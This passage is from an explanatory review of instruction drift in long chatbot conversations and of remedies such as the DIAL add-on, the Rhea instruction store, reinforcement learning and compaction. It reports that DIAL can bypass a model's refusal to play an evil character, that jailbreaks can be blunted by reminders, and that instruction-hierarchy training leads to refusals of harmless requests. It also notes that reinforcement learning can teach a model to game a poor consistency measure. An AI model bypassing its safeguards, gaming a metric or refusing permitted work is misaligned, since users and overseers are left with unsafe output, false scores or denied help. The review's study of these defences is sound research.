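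Another method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice for each token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It worked very well in the first round but much less well later. In *DIAL*'s tests, it also cut the rate at which a server produced text by 14% to 59%.

*DIAL* trains a small add-on network to imitate this guidance in a single run. The add-on reads the instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal state at every token, so the instruction doesn't have to compete with the conversation for attention. The model runs at 96–99% of its normal speed. When the concept was given once, the model scored 0.69 out of 2 for expressing it in the tenth reply, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary prompt, though this was still a large drop from 1.55 in the first reply.

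The add-on is better at producing general qualities than at meeting exact requirements. When Gemma-2-9B had to put a particular word in a particular position, it succeeded 89.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 10.5% with the add-on alone. Because the add-on makes a model follow instructions more strongly, including harmful ones, it can also bypass a refusal. Phi-4 would not play an evil character when prompted, but partly did so when the add-on supplied the instruction, scoring 24.4 out of 100 for the trait.

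### Storing instructions apart from the conversation

Software can also keep a separate list of lasting instructions and rebuild the model's input at every turn. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A small classifier checks each user message for instructions that apply to all later replies, such as "All future answers must be less than 30 words". The system copies these to a block at the start of the input. It compresses the model's old replies, then includes each past exchange in full, in compressed form or not at all, depending on how the exchange compares with the current question.

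Removing the separate block cut the system's adherence score on a test of lasting instructions from 8.18 to 1.95, below the 5.76 that the same model scored with its ordinary history. The system chooses old messages by topic, so its search leaves out a rule such as "begin every answer with the letter O" when the question is about sport.

Discarding all the model's old replies gave a score of 7.89, and keeping them in full gave 6.63. This fits the evidence that earlier replies can do harm, although the two versions also differed in length.

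The two versions of the paper report different speeds. In the first, replies in conversations of more than 60 turns took 29.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 27.3 seconds with the full history. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a revised version by the same group, reports 9.4 seconds. Both versions report a response quality of 7.36 out of 10 in those conversations, compared with 6.32 for the full history. The two versions used different retrieval settings, so it is unclear whether the speed and quality figures come from the same runs.

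The classifier is the weak point. Its reported accuracy implies that it found 34 of 38 lasting instructions and stored 21 ordinary messages by mistake. When Hong and colleagues deliberately dropped all the lasting instructions, adherence fell to about 2.0. Adding one ordinary message to the block lowered adherence only to about 7.7, so they accept storing some ordinary messages to miss fewer lasting instructions. All their tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might gain less.

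### Training a model to keep instructions

Chatbots have traditionally learned to follow instructions mostly from short exchanges, and Li and colleagues attribute drift to the mismatch with long conversations. The *DIAL* researchers tried to reduce drift by lengthening the training conversations, placing one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests. The add-on's combined score for expressing the concept, answering the request and writing fluently then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten replies, whereas the original add-on's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. Training on one processor took 12 hours instead of 4.

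The same change did not help a second version, which adjusted the model's weights and read the instruction from a line of text. When that line appeared only once, the score was 0.12 by the tenth reply. The extra training turns were unrelated to the instruction, so they may have taught the model to handle a long history but not to keep following an instruction throughout it. The add-on did not need to learn this because it received the instruction again at every token.

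Reinforcement learning can reward consistency more directly. The model holds whole conversations, a scoring system rates how well its replies fit the assigned persona, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by over 55% this way. The method requires access to the model's weights and a good measure of consistency. If the measure is poor, the model learns to score well on it without being consistent, the same danger as with the corrections that named 18 symptoms.

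Another kind of training teaches a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which a user's message or a web page conflicted with the system prompt and the desired answer ignored the conflicting instruction. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the system prompt, and the desired answer followed it. The training improved resistance to various attacks by as much as 63%, and it helped against some kinds of attack that were not in the training data. But it also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests.

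Training a model on attacks before it encounters real ones is the closest counterpart to inoculation. Like inoculation, it should make little difference when no later message conflicts with the early instruction.

### Where the instruction goes, and what a summary leaves out

A system prompt normally comes first, but a developer can also put a rule at the end of the conversation, just before the reply, or in both places. For prompts that contain long documents, OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommends putting instructions both before and after the documents, or before them if the instructions appear only once. That advice concerns single prompts, and other models may differ, since the positions that models use best have changed between generations.

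In 2023, Yueqi Xie and colleagues tested a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They placed a reminder to behave responsibly before and after each user message, and the success rate of attacks on ChatGPT fell from 67% to 19%. We can't tell from this result which of the two reminders caused the drop, or whether an instruction given 50 messages earlier would still have an effect.

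Placing a rule just before the reply has a clear advantage against drift in principle, because no later message can come between the two. *Rhea* instead leaves the rules at the start and shortens what follows.

A rule's position matters less if the software deletes the rule. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many systems replace the old turns with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, that rule is no longer in the context. A later violation then isn't instruction drift in the strict sense, but the user sees the same failure.

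*Governance Decay* (2026) measures how often agents broke a policy after compaction. The violation rate was 38% when the software kept only recent turns, 36% with layered summaries, and 26% with a single summary written by a language model. A method that kept the oldest turn as well as recent ones had no violations, because the oldest turn contained the policy. It would presumably fail for a rule that the user gave halfway through the conversation. Pinning the policy so that compaction couldn't remove it also reduced violations to zero under every method.

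How often agents broke the rules depended mainly on which model wrote the summary, and much less on which model acted on it. Switching to a more obedient agent therefore helps little if the summariser has dropped the rule. The risk is greatest for rules specific to one deployment, such as a company's refund policy, because the model has no other source for them. Its training may still lead it to refuse to do something plainly harmful, even if the summary omits the rule against it.

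Repeated summaries make the problem worse. Violations rose from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds. If each summary drops the rule with the same probability *q*, and an agent always breaks a rule it can't see, then

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.78

which gives a *q* of about 32%. That is in the same range as the violation rates for the individual methods, so the increase doesn't require later summaries to be any worse than the first.

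Compression can also harm the task itself. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents worked through tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the natural context and by 0.50 with a compressed one. At those rates, an agent that succeeded on 90% of 2-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks with the natural context and 36% with the compressed one. But Wan and colleagues raised scores on their tasks by regularly deleting all but the latest exchange. The effects may differ because only some tasks need the results of earlier steps. In *Rhea*'s tests on conversations, rolling summaries scored 1.49 out of 10, while selective retrieval with a separate block for instructions scored 7.36.

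### Which remedies people share

Repetition works in both people and models, at least judging by their behaviour. Hearing a case three times slowed the loss of persuasion in the 1968 trial study, and boosters prolong inoculation. But a booster refreshes a faded memory, while a reminder to a model usually repeats text already in its context. The reminders in the persona study also wore off within a few turns, whereas people keep some benefit for weeks.

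A separate store of instructions resembles a checklist or a note on the fridge. Each keeps an intention available separately from other work, but only if someone writes it down. Corrections that name the behaviour resemble coaching, and reinforcement learning loosely resembles practice with feedback.

People have no equivalent of split-softmax or of *DIAL*'s adjustment at every token, because nobody can set the share of a listener's attention that goes to the first thing they heard. Deleting a conversation and rebuilding it from selected parts has no human counterpart either. People do reduce what they hear to a gist, as compaction does, but they can't choose a sentence in advance and be certain of remembering it word for word.

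### When an early instruction holds too well

A remedy that makes an instruction last can also keep it in force after the user changes it. Suppose a user asks for answers in French and later asks for English. The software in *Rhea* adds each new lasting instruction to its block, and its update rule has no step for removing an old one. Both instructions would then appear at the start of every input, and the model would have to work out which one still applies. A message stored by mistake would also stay, so a request to keep one answer short could shorten all later answers.

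A scheduled reminder has the same weakness if nobody updates its text. After the user asks to switch to English, a reminder to answer in French would be more recent than that request. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an outdated preference misled Qwen2.5-7B more often when it was closer to the question. Split-softmax could cause a similar problem if the system prompt lets users choose the language but names French as the default, because it gives the whole system prompt more weight and the user's message less.

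Average compliance can hide this failure. Imagine a remedy that raises compliance with a rule from 70% to 95%, whether or not the user has withdrawn it, and suppose that users withdraw it in a tenth of conversations. The share of correct replies rises from

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

to

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%

The share of correct replies to users who changed their minds has fallen from 30% to 5%, even though the remedy looks like a clear success. The experiments on reminders, split-softmax and separate storage measured how well models kept to an instruction, but didn't report what happened when someone legitimately withdrew it.

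Models can show both rigidity and drift in the same conversation. In 2024 Jianhao Yan and colleagues tested what models do when a user corrects them and asks them to use the correction from then on. The models often stuck to what they already believed, which looks like rigidity to the user. Those that accepted the correction tended to return to their original answers as the conversation went on, which looks like drift. In both cases the model followed its default instead of the correction, so strengthening the correction would help with both problems, while strengthening the model's earlier position would make them worse.

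Average accuracy in *SEQUOR* returned to about its first-turn level when new constraints replaced old ones, so rigidity isn't inevitable. The software around a model could help with such replacements by recording who gave each instruction, how long it should last and which later message, if any, changed it. It could then repeat to the model only the rules still in force. Changes that nobody states outright are harder to handle. A classifier that already mistakes ordinary messages for lasting instructions would probably handle these poorly, so asking the user may be safer than guessing.
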